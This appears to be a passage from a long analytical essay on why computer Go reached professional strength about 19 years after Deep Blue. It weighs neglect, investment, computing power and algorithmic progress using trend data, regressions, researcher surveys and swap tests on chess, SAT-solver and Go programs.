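
Together, the Go programmers who entered tournaments may have put in several times as much work as Deep Blue's designers, yet their programs still lost to children. Much of this work was duplicated, because the programmers worked separately and mostly in secret. In 1998, the organisers of the FOST Cup disqualified the programs in first and second place for plagiarising Handtalk. The lack of a large team or shared code to build on may therefore have held computer Go back more than a shortage of hours did.

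Wilcox's two programs show why it is risky to read too much into hours of work. His first program took seven person-years and needed an IBM mainframe. Nemesis, his second, played about as well but took only one person-year. It took less work because Wilcox already knew what to build.

People who worked on Go at the time didn't generally describe it as neglected. Martin Müller wrote in his review *Computer Go 1984–2000* that Go programs lagged far behind programs for most other games "despite considerable work". Bouzy and Cazenave, as described earlier, rejected neglect as the explanation for weak play on the small board. All three wrote Go programs, so they had some reason to think the problem was hard and that people had worked on it seriously.

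According to the British Go Association, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that Go would be even harder to program than chess, because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious". Hardly anyone had tried to write a Go program by then, so his opinion is harder to dismiss as an excuse for past failures. He also thought that a reasonable Go program would need either a formal statement of good strategy or the ability to learn.

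### One stone a year

Go programs improved fairly steadily, whatever effort went into them. Grace estimated that they had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. In the Ing challenges, the lowest handicap at which a program had won fell from 17 stones in 1991 to 11 in 1997. (A 17-stone handicap gives Black 16 extra moves, because Black would have moved first anyway.) This drop averages one stone a year, but four of the six stones came in 1995, and there was no improvement in the last three years of the contest. The later data are smoother. Zen's rating on KGS, an online Go server, rose by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013.

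The early figures are much less reliable. Fotland warned that before programs began to play on KGS, they seldom entered human tournaments, so people were mostly guessing at their strength. Results also depended on how well the opponent knew the program. In an extreme case from Nick Wedd's records at computer-go.info, two young players of about amateur 6 dan lost to Handtalk in 1995 after giving it 13 stones. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur at 5 kyu, gave the commercial version 20 stones and won. He had spent many games learning to exploit its weaknesses.

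A comparison with chess counts against the neglect explanation. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, by Grace's estimate. At that rate, a program needs about 40 years to go from a beginner's 800 to Kasparov's 2851. In Go, about 40 steps separate a 30-kyu beginner from the best professionals, and programs were climbing about one step a year. Go programs were therefore crossing the human range about as fast as chess programs had, although no large team was working on them. If a shortage of people had been the main obstacle, Go programs should have progressed more slowly than chess programs.

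Go's programmers had the advantage of starting later, though, and might have progressed even faster with teams as large as those in chess. Both rates are averages over noisy data. Still, the comparison suggests that Go programs were improving before a rich company took an interest.

### Forecasts from the trend

Forecasters who extended this trend disagreed by almost a decade. Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation, described earlier, implied that programs would overtake humans in 2015. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs were gaining about one dan a year and wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade, around 2024.

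The two probably disagreed more about the distance left than about the speed of progress. Professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones, so a top professional is less than nine stones stronger than a new professional. Anyone who treated professional and amateur ranks as equal steps would have expected a longer wait. Handicap results avoid that problem. Around 2014, Crazy Stone could beat a top professional when given four extra stones. At one stone a year, it would have reached an even match in about 2018, two years after AlphaGo.

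Forecasters who relied on judgement were just as divided. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, expected a wait of about another decade. According to Brundage, Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage also mentions that game AI specialists at a meeting around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. They were right, and theirs was the only one of these forecasts that depended on investment.

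Even after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, outsiders weren't sure it would beat Lee Sedol. The day before the first game, forecasters on the prediction sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave it about a 65 percent chance of winning.

### What DeepMind's arrival changed

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a professional, Fan Hui. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui.

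Other programs were improving quickly at the same time. In the months before DeepMind's announcement, a team of one or two people at Facebook improved its program darkforest by two or three dan, to a solid 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. Both had added neural networks, as AlphaGo had. Facebook's researchers had substantial hardware, up to 64 graphics processors, but without a large team they made as much progress as would ordinarily take several years.

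This suggests that somebody would have reached professional level fairly soon without DeepMind. One of these programs might have needed another two or three years, judging from the trend and how fast they were improving. If so, the large investment of 2014 and 2015 brought the milestone forward by a few years at most. We can't infer from this what the same money would have achieved in 1990.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of schedule?

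Two AI risk researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the size of AlphaGo's advance as a test case when debating whether AI will develop gradually or in sudden leaps (transcript in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, 2021). Christiano, who expects mostly gradual progress, thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He thought Go programs could improve so quickly because there had been "extremely little investment" in making them play better.

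Christiano first compared AlphaGo with the trend Grace had published before DeepMind's results. Programs had reached about amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra computing power during play. The gain was about one stone a year. The best humans were only another one or two stones ahead, so passing them did not require a big break from the trend.

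Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen handicap stones as a measure in hindsight because they made the curve look smooth. He asked what the history of chess would look like if people measured it in pawn handicaps. He thought going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was a huge leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had really been 5 dan under normal playing conditions.

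Christiano answered the first objection by explaining that he used "stone" to mean a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points, which was DeepMind's conversion, so he was already measuring on the scale that Yudkowsky preferred. DeepMind's ratings fit his count, since AlphaGo on a single machine was 961 points, or 4.2 stones, ahead of Crazy Stone.

The choice of starting date is a bigger weakness. Brundage noted that the best ranks on KGS had risen more slowly in the years before AlphaGo. If the trend starts in 2012, AlphaGo made up for that slowdown and landed about where the line predicted. Compared with the best programs of early 2015, it made about four years of progress in one year. Both descriptions are correct, but the long trend was more useful for predicting when the milestone would come.

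Christiano agreed that the later, self-taught program was far ahead of the trend. The debaters call it AlphaZero, but the ratings they use are those of AlphaGo Zero. It was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the programs of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and some more time because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. That left seven to nine years, but his final best guess was ten, up from five or six at the start of the conversation.

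Christiano finally conceded a large jump and explained it by the small size of the field. In his view, a single good project can transform a small field that few people care about. Once a technology matters to the economy, many companies work on it and take the easy gains early, which leaves less room for a large jump. Yudkowsky doubted that this rule is reliable and offered the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as counterexamples. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that this was closely connected with how few people had worked on it.

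### What the money bought

The jump in Go playing strength followed an increase in investment, which seems to support Christiano's assumption that investment was what had been missing. A graph of playing strength would show the same jump if Go had needed a new idea and a well-paid team had found it, or if it had needed expensive machines and Google had bought them.

DeepMind's tests of incomplete versions of AlphaGo suggest which case applies. The version closest to the older programs relied on playouts alone. Judging by the ratings, it would have scored only about 6 percent against Crazy Stone, which was largely one man's work. A serious attempt would have done better, since DeepMind's team had no reason to perfect a version it did not intend to use. Still, nearly all of the team's lead came from the neural networks, not from putting more labour into the old method.

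Those networks also came from investment, but mostly in problems other than Go. Scientific American explained that AlphaGo used the same type of network that had recently transformed image recognition. Researchers who wanted computers to label photographs had done much of the work, which doesn't appear in any count of effort on Go. A forecaster in 2010 who watched only Go programmers would have missed the most important source of progress. Ignoring the Go programmers would also have been a mistake, because DeepMind needed people who knew the game. Brundage pointed out that David Silver and Aja Huang, two of the main developers, had long experience with computer Go. The small Go community had therefore trained some of the people who made the large investment succeed.

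Companies also tend to invest when success already looks possible. Deep Thought had played at grandmaster level before IBM built Deep Blue, and chess programs' ratings had risen steadily for decades, so IBM could roughly estimate how much further it had to go. Companies had no similar evidence for Go in 1997, but they did by 2014, when programs were only four stones behind the professionals and neural networks were working well in other areas. If companies wait for signs like these, investment and breakthroughs will coincide even when the investment contributes little.

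The most useful evidence would be a large, well-funded Go project from the 1980s or 1990s. The closest match on Fotland's list is the Japanese AI Team, which placed fourth in 1992, but we can't draw a conclusion from that result without knowing the team's size or how much it spent.

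## How much of the progress computing power explains

Records of hardware are better than records of working time, because programmers often reported which computer they used. Thompson and colleagues collected such reports for chess and Go to see how playing strength rose with computing power. If faster machines account for most of the improvement, a shortage of programmers can't have been the main reason the Go milestone came late, though a shortage of money to buy machines still could have been.

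### Fitting a line

The chess data run from Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo in 2019. Until 2006 the ratings come from games against people, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. The Go data start in 1990, because few earlier records include the hardware. Thompson and colleagues worked out each Go program's rank from its human opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted it to Elo with the European Go Federation's formula.

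They then fitted a straight line to each game:

Elo = a + b log₁₀(C),

where C is computing power, measured in positions per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go. The logarithm goes up by 1 whenever C grows tenfold, so b is the number of Elo points that go with ten times the computing power.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold increase (b) | 242 | 246 |
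| Standard error of b | 16 | 24 |
| R-squared | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 Elo | 396 Elo |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |

For chess, a is 1,078. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, so its predicted rating is about 3,087, which is about 240 points above Kasparov's highest rating.

The two values of b are almost equal, which is surprising because the search that won at chess did so little for Go. But the Go line covers programs that used hand-written evaluation, then Monte Carlo tree search, then neural networks. Its slope may reflect programmers' switch to methods that could use more computing power, rather than how much a faster machine would have improved any one method.

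R-squared measures how closely the points follow the line. In chess, the sum of squared errors is 88 percent smaller with the line's predictions than with the average rating as the guess for every program. In Go, it is only 49 percent smaller. A Go program one typical error above the line would score about 91 percent against a program on the line with the same computing power, compared with 74 percent in chess.

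The lower R-squared for Go may mean that methods mattered more there, which would fit the large gains from Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks. It may also reflect worse data, since Go ratings estimated from ranks and handicaps are rough. Computing power is also measured in positions per second for chess, which depends partly on how efficiently the program is written, but in arithmetic operations per second for Go, which depends only on the machine.

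Multiplying the slope by the yearly growth in computing power gives about 71 Elo points a year for Go, out of a total yearly gain of 84, and 34 out of 38 for chess. By this calculation, computing power is associated with 85 to 90 percent of the rise in both games, though the 84 points are an average since the 1970s and the growth in computing power is measured only from 1990. The R-squared of 0.49 for Go does not mean that computing power produced 49 percent of the progress, although Thompson and colleagues describe their results in roughly that way.

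### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo

The growth rates give a rough estimate of how long Go should have taken after chess, if hardware was all that was missing. AlphaGo used about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, by the estimate quoted earlier. At the 38 percent a year typical of chess programs, growth of that size takes

ln(7,500) / ln(1.38) ≈ 28 years.

Computing power in Go doubled about every year, and at that rate the increase would take only 13 years. The actual lag between the two matches was 19 years, which corresponds to growth of about 60 percent a year.

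This is suggestive, but the 7,500 figure comes from a very rough count. Thompson and colleagues didn't know exactly what hardware AlphaGo ran on. They added up 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors and 48 of Google's specialised chips, then assumed that each of these chips contained 16 processors, because they describe Deep Blue as having 480 processors on 30 chips. That gives AlphaGo about 36,000 processors, 75 times as many as Deep Blue.

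Both assumptions are doubtful. By Hsu's account, Deep Blue's 480 processors were separate chips, so AlphaGo had fewer than five times as many chips, not 75 times as many processors. Each of Google's chips had about 65,000 multiplying units, and counting each unit as a processor would instead raise the estimate. That count is surely too generous, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as a processor.

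| Method of counting | AlphaGo's computing power relative to Deep Blue | Years at 38% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips against chips | 470 times | 19 | 9 |
| 16 processors in every chip | 7,500 times | 28 | 13 |
| Every multiplying unit on Google's chips | 650,000 times | 42 | 19 |

The actual 19 years falls inside or at the edge of all three ranges, but this is weak evidence because the test could hardly fail. All three counts also leave out the weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, and Deep Blue needed no comparable training.

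Growth in computing power also depends partly on decisions about spending. Even in the original estimate, better processors account for a factor of only 100, and using more of them accounts for the remaining factor of 75. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of Go hardware peaked twice, first in 2008, when the creators of the program MoGo ran it on supercomputers in the hope of beating a professional, and again with AlphaGo. In chess the cost peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, because people who had already beaten the champion preferred cheaper machines. The 38 percent therefore includes two decades in which nobody was trying to reach a milestone, while the rate for Go includes the spending on AlphaGo that it is supposed to predict.

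Holding the budget fixed gives a cleaner comparison. The computing power that a given sum could buy for chess grew by about 48 percent a year, close to the usual pace of improvement in chips. At that rate, a team with Deep Blue's hardware budget could have bought 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power in 2020, about 23 years later. On these numbers, DeepMind's willingness to spend more brought the match forward by about four years.

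We also can't infer how much computing power Go required from AlphaGo's hardware, since AlphaGo Zero later needed only a twelfth as many specialised chips. If a twelfth of the hardware had been enough in 2016, the estimates would shrink by about eight years at the chess rate and four at the Go rate. But AlphaGo Zero could manage with less hardware only because its program was better, so the computing power a milestone needs depends on the algorithms available.

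(One figure in the same work is best ignored. Thompson and colleagues write that computing power in Go has grown a hundred billion-fold since 1990, doubling every year. That many doublings would take until about 2026, several years after they wrote. They also give a figure of 390 million, which does fit.)

### Two trends that rise together

The main weakness of the regression is that programs and computers improved at the same time. Fitting a line to computing power alone therefore attributes to it the effects of any other improvement made over the same period.

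Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power added only 120 Elo points in chess, and that better programming added 17 points a year on any machine. Computing power in chess grew tenfold about every seven years, so in that time programs would gain 120 points from hardware and about 120 from software. The regression would then give 240 points per tenfold increase in computing power, almost exactly what Thompson and colleagues found, even though hardware caused only half the gain. The R-squared could still be close to 1, since hardware and software would both improve smoothly.

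The regression also leaves out effort. Thompson and colleagues start from a standard economic model in which output depends on labour, ordinary capital, computing power and general productivity, then drop labour because it changes slowly compared with computing power. They cite the US weather agency, whose staff fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. But in Go, the unusually large team behind AlphaGo also had far more hardware than any earlier team. The larger team's contribution is therefore counted as an effect of computing power, so we can't use the regression to determine whether Go was neglected.

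### The case for causation

Thompson and colleagues accept that correlations over time don't normally establish a cause, so they rely instead on experiments by engineers. A weather agency, for instance, can test whether a computer twice as fast would improve its forecast by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours and comparing the results. They add that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which would be strange if it made no difference.

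Similar experiments exist for both games. When planning their machine, Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, somewhat less than the regression's 242. According to the ratings given earlier, AlphaGo gained 557 points when it went from one graphics processor to two, but only about 250 points per tenfold increase when it went from two to eight, so the gain from more computing power varies even within one program.

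These experiments leave little doubt that computing power improves play. They do not show how much of the historical improvement it caused, because they kept the program fixed, while in practice programs also changed over time. Data on protein folding, another of the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, show how much a comparison between programs can differ from an experiment on one program. Across five programs that predict the shapes of proteins, ten times the computing power was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The group behind Rosetta@home, which borrows time on tens of thousands of computers, gave one program more computing power. For the hardest proteins, the gain per tenfold increase was 3 percent according to the text and 0.3 points according to the accompanying table. Either way, it was less than half the gain in the comparison between programs.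 Two of those five programs were versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which had new methods as well as more computing power.

Thompson and colleagues also ran a statistical check called first differences. It tests whether larger increases in computing power from one observation to the next go with larger increases in program strength, rather than whether programs with more computing power are stronger. This keeps two steady trends from producing a correlation just because both rise over time.

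The effect held up fairly well in Go, at 209 Elo points per tenfold increase, with an R-squared of 0.24. In chess it fell to 93 points, with an R-squared of 0.03 and a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 200. The check is harsh, as they point out, because programmers may need time to make good use of a new machine. The chess version also seems too noisy to support a conclusion. Its typical error is 1,767 Elo points, nearly the gap between a beginner and Kasparov, and it has 82 observations while the main regression had 31, with no explanation of the difference.

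So the result for Go is more robust, despite its lower R-squared. But even for Go, the check can't separate the effect of better hardware from the effect of more staff, because projects that suddenly got much better machines also tended to suddenly get more people.

Other evidence suggests that computing power played a smaller role. Grace estimated in 2013 that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in each game, though the data were very noisy. In swap tests, which run new programs on old machines or old programs on new ones, algorithms also account for more of the progress than they do in the regressions. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, because Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". By that definition, Monte Carlo tree search counts toward hardware's share because it was of little use on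 a slow computer. That is the wrong way to divide the credit for someone deciding whether to hire researchers or buy machines.

### Asking researchers

A different approach is to ask people in the field what would have happened with less of each input. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if there had been half as much of one input. Between 59 and 71 people answered each version of the question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions.

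| Input cut by half over a decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% | 60% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from 2023, in which respondents again expected slower falls in computing costs to reduce progress the most. This time they ranked progress in algorithms among the least important inputs, along with researcher effort. Answers varied widely, and Grace and colleagues took the modest differences between inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

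The computing question is not quite comparable with the others. It told respondents in 2016 that costs had fallen by a factor of 20 and asked them to imagine a factor of 5, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. By the end of the decade computing would then have been four times as expensive, whereas the effort question only halved the number of researchers. If each doubling of the price costs the same share of progress, the 2016 answer implies a loss of 29 percent for one doubling, practically the same as for halving the researchers. The 2022 answer implies 37 percent, against 25 for researchers. (The price gap would have opened gradually, so this correction may be too large.)

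The answers also total more than they would if faster computers and better algorithms contributed separately. If separate contributions made up all the progress, halving both would lose half of it, so the answers to those two questions should total about 50 percent. The medians total 100 percent in 2016 and 110 percent in 2022. Respondents may have thought that the two inputs multiply each other, since a large neural network is useless without fast chips, which in turn do little without a method that can use them. If the inputs do multiply, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

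Or the respondents may have answered carelessly. Grace and colleagues found many answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the computing question gave 75 percent as a sample answer, while the questions on data, funding and algorithms gave 20 percent. The respondents' knowledge of recent AI history was also unreliable. Scott Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the 2022 group expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019.

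Another concern is who answered the survey. AI Impacts ran it again in December 2024, and its organisers thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Those researchers have the most experience of what very large amounts of computing power can do.

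Still, the answers on researcher effort bear directly on neglect, and they changed little between 2016 and 2022. If halving the number of researchers would reduce progress by 25 to 30 percent, and doubling it would have the opposite effect, a field with twice as many researchers would advance 33 to 43 percent faster. A milestone ten years away would arrive in seven to seven and a half years, rather than the five expected if a shortage of researchers were the only obstacle.

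## Running new programs on old machines, and old programs on new ones

In a swap test, researchers run a new program on an old machine or an old program on a new one. This can separate the contributions of programs and machines to progress more cleanly than the regressions and surveys did.

### Two programs and two machines

AI Impacts' *Research topic*, a list of projects that might help forecast AI, proposed two such experiments. In one, an AI researcher would take a problem from the 1980s and solve it again on a 1980s computer, using modern knowledge. In the other, someone who knew only what researchers knew about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s would use a modern computer. AI Impacts suggested students for this, if "their education is incomplete in the right ways". It guessed that each project would take about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, and that searching for existing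 programs that had run on unusually strong or weak hardware would take about 80 hours.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) specified a chess version of this experiment and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it well. The experimenter takes two leading programs from very different years, each with the type of machine its programmers wrote it for. The experimenter then measures how little computing power the new program needs to beat the old one on the old machine, and how much the old program needs to beat the new one on the new machine.

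Suppose the new program can beat the old one with 1 percent of the old machine's computing power, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new machine's computing power to beat the new one. Better software then reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new level. The extra factor of 100 comes from adapting software to bigger computers, using techniques that help little on slow ones. Christiano wanted to measure this extra gain separately because it makes software research look more productive than it would be without faster machines.

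The same design works for a milestone, with an old and a new program each run on an old and a new machine. The old program on the old machine falls short, and the new program on the new machine succeeds. The results of running the new program on the old machine and the old program on the new one help explain the delay.

| New program on old machine | Old program on new machine | Likely reason for the delay |
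|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Missing ideas or too little work on the program |
| Fails | Succeeds | Missing computing power |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Either better software or a faster machine would have been enough |
| Fails | Fails | Both were missing, or the new software only works well on a big machine |

If the new program succeeds on the old machine, there was a hardware overhang, meaning that machines were already fast enough for the milestone but programs were not yet good enough. The cause could be either a missing idea or too little work on the problem, since both would leave a fast machine without a good program. To tell them apart, one has to look at how the program improved. Hundreds of small refinements suggest that more programmers would have reached the milestone sooner, while a single insight that took decades to find suggests a technical barrier.

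### Modern chess on old desktops

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already run half of this experiment. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program from 2016, play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Hippke simulated old computers by limiting how many positions the program could search, then used old benchmark results to find real processors of the same speed. Stockfish 8 dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, sold for desktop computers in 1994, managed 70 million, so a home computer running this later software could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him.

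The 2021 rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors. These measurements are more reliable than general benchmarks. Hippke started from a known rating of 3302 at 17.5 million positions per move, then had the program play a copy of itself with half the thinking time to measure the loss in rating, and repeated this twelve times. The table shows every fourth step, so each row has a sixteenth of the computing power of the row above.

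| Positions searched per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 desktop computer. Desktops didn't reach that level until about 2006 with the programs then available, so the overhang was about ten years.

The 1997 date may be too cautious. By interpolation between Hippke's ratings, reaching Kasparov's rating of 2851 takes about 83,000 positions per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second, so it would need about 13 seconds per move, while a player in a championship match has around three minutes. Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions in those three minutes. But computer and human ratings may not match, and very old machines had less memory than the tests allowed.

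Some of Stockfish's strength also comes from modern computers. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which a programmer with a 1997 desktop could not have done. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old team had available, but it is hard to remove years of tuning from a program.

A ten-year overhang is not in itself a sign of neglect. Chess had one even though it had more programmers than any other game. With hindsight, programmers can almost always write a better program for an old machine.

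### Old chess programs on new machines

Testing old programs on new machines was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first considered Fritz, the strongest commercial program of 1997, but could not connect it to modern testing software. Rebel 6, from another leading chess series of the time, did work, and it lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish 14.

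A score of zero gives only a minimum for the rating gap, about 1,100 points under the Elo formula. Slowing Stockfish down would have produced closer games but repeated the earlier experiment.

Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running the program. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing power raised its rating by 189 points, which is 50 percent of the gap between the two versions on a public rating list, or 30 percent of the larger gap in the Stockfish team's tests of one version against another. Hippke credited algorithms with the remaining 50 to 70 percent.

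Measuring progress in doublings of speed avoids the choice between rating scales. The new software was equivalent to a 32-fold speedup, or five doublings, and the new hardware to an 8-fold speedup, or three. By this count, software provided five of the eight doublings, or about 63 percent of the progress. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

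Thompson and colleagues' regression, by contrast, linked most of the rise in chess ratings to computing power, partly because its estimate for computing power included the effect of software improvements made in the same years. Another reason may be its assumption that ten times the computing power adds 242 points at every level. In Hippke's ratings, Stockfish 8 gained about 750 points per tenfold increase at the slow end of the table and only about 80 at the fast end. Houdini 3, an earlier program, also gained less and less from extra speed, though its gains began to shrink at a different point.

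If most programs flatten out like this, the steady historical trend came from a series of programs, each able to benefit from machine speeds at which the previous one had almost stopped improving. In that case, progress depended on both faster machines and new programs, but the regression attributed nearly all of it to the machines.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new SAT solvers on both old and new computers. A SAT solver tries to find values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a PC from 1999 and a machine from 2019, and counted how many of 200 problems each solver could finish within 15 minutes.

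| Average number of problems solved | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old machine beat the old solvers on the new machine by 94 problems to 80. But if we count every problem that at least one of a group's three solvers solved, the two groups tied at 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

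On average, the new machine alone added 27 solved problems and the new software alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the progress appeared only when both changed. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the other two modern solvers did there. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on one twenty years newer.

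The study also gives some evidence about how much of the progress came from new ideas and how much from labour. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written solvers based on different generations of algorithm, all in the same simple style. On the 2019 machine, his version of an algorithm from the early 1960s solved 4 problems, or 45 with a step that simplified the formula first. His version of clause learning, the main new idea of the late 1990s, solved 98, or 104 with the extra step. The three modern solvers, which combine clause learning with two decades of refinements, solved 191 on average. A good deal of the progress thus came from refinements that more programmers could probably have made sooner.

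The new solvers had an advantage because the test problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and developers had used those problems for tuning. But Fichte and colleagues left out solvers that use several processor cores at once, which favoured the old machine.

### How early could a computer have won at Go?

A modern Go program relies on a neural network, which has to be trained before any machine can run it. A swap test for Go therefore has to consider training and running separately.

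Running the network takes fairly little computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the size of the network in KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Evaluating one position takes about 17 billion arithmetic operations. At one operation per clock cycle, a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common processor in 1997, would need about a minute. A commenter on Christiano's proposal reported that KataGo plays at about 5 dan on an online server when it evaluates only one position per move.

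A 1997 desktop could have played Go at roughly 5 dan if the network had fitted into its memory. The best program of 1997 needed ten extra moves to beat Taiwanese children of about that strength.

But nobody could have trained the network on that desktop. In Wu's shorter experiments, KataGo approached professional strength after the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations. That comes to about 4 × 10^19 operations, which the Pentium would need 4,500 years to perform. Playing strength on an old machine is therefore weak evidence of when the program could first have existed.

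Training has become much cheaper since DeepMind built its Go programs. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, attempts to copy the first AlphaGo failed, partly because its archive of human games was hard to obtain. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and volunteers began pooling their home computers to train a copy called Leela Zero. Facebook built its own version, ELF OpenGo. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program, running on a single graphics processor, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then used a small fraction of the hardware to train KataGo, which beat ELF OpenGo.

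| Program | Hardware for training | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 specialised Google chips for several days | 41 chip-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks | 74 processor-years |
| KataGo | about 27 graphics processors for 19 days | 1.4 processor-years |

KataGo also needed only about a tenth of the computing power of Leela Zero, in a comparison Wu calls conservative. Wu removed six sets of techniques one at a time and found that each had made training between 1.25 and 1.65 times faster. Together they account for a speedup of about 9 times, though Wu thought the true figure was higher. One technique trains the network to predict who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, so it can learn which areas it misjudged as well as who won. Several of the techniques revived ideas from before AlphaZero.

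This looks like the progress that the neglect explanation predicts. Within about two years of the basic method becoming public, one programmer could combine modest improvements to make it work with far less computation.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when a computer could first have beaten a top Go professional. Suppose a company had known Wu's methods in advance and could spend as much on training as Facebook spent on ELF OpenGo. KataGo's main training run used about a fiftieth of ELF's computing power, and the shorter run that approached professional strength used about a five-hundredth. For chess, computing power per dollar grew by about 48 percent a year. At that rate, it grows 50-fold in ten years and 500-fold in sixteen, so the company could have trained a near-professional program in about 2003 and a superhuman one in about 2009. Chips for neural networks probably improved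 faster. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, the dates would be 2010 and 2013.

Around 2010 therefore seems a fair guess, though it could easily be wrong by several years. On this estimate, missing knowledge explains about six of the 19 years between Deep Blue's win and AlphaGo's, and slow or expensive machines about 13. The estimate also assumes that the company trained the right network at the first attempt. A real project would have taken longer, because researchers who still had to discover the methods would have needed many failed runs. These numbers fit fairly well with Brundage's doubt that AlphaGo's algorithms could have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier.

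The cost has continued to fall. Eric Jang, a former Google researcher, said in a 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*) that work that had cost DeepMind millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. His Go program, *AutoGo* (2026), which he built with the help of AI coding tools, won 77 percent of its games against a recent KataGo network. But the best networks can still take a lot of computing to train. Later versions of KataGo took over 15,000 processor-days, about thirty times as many as the original, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

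### Old and new methods in language models

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models, which learn by predicting text and are used in chatbots. The researchers measure software progress by how much less computing power a newer method needs to train an equally good model.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, used a regression on 230 published models to estimate that better methods reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The transformer, the dominant network design since its introduction in 2017, accounted for only about a fifth of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Other estimates of yearly progress are often similar, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading, because some concern the resources needed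 to train a model and others the resources needed to run it.

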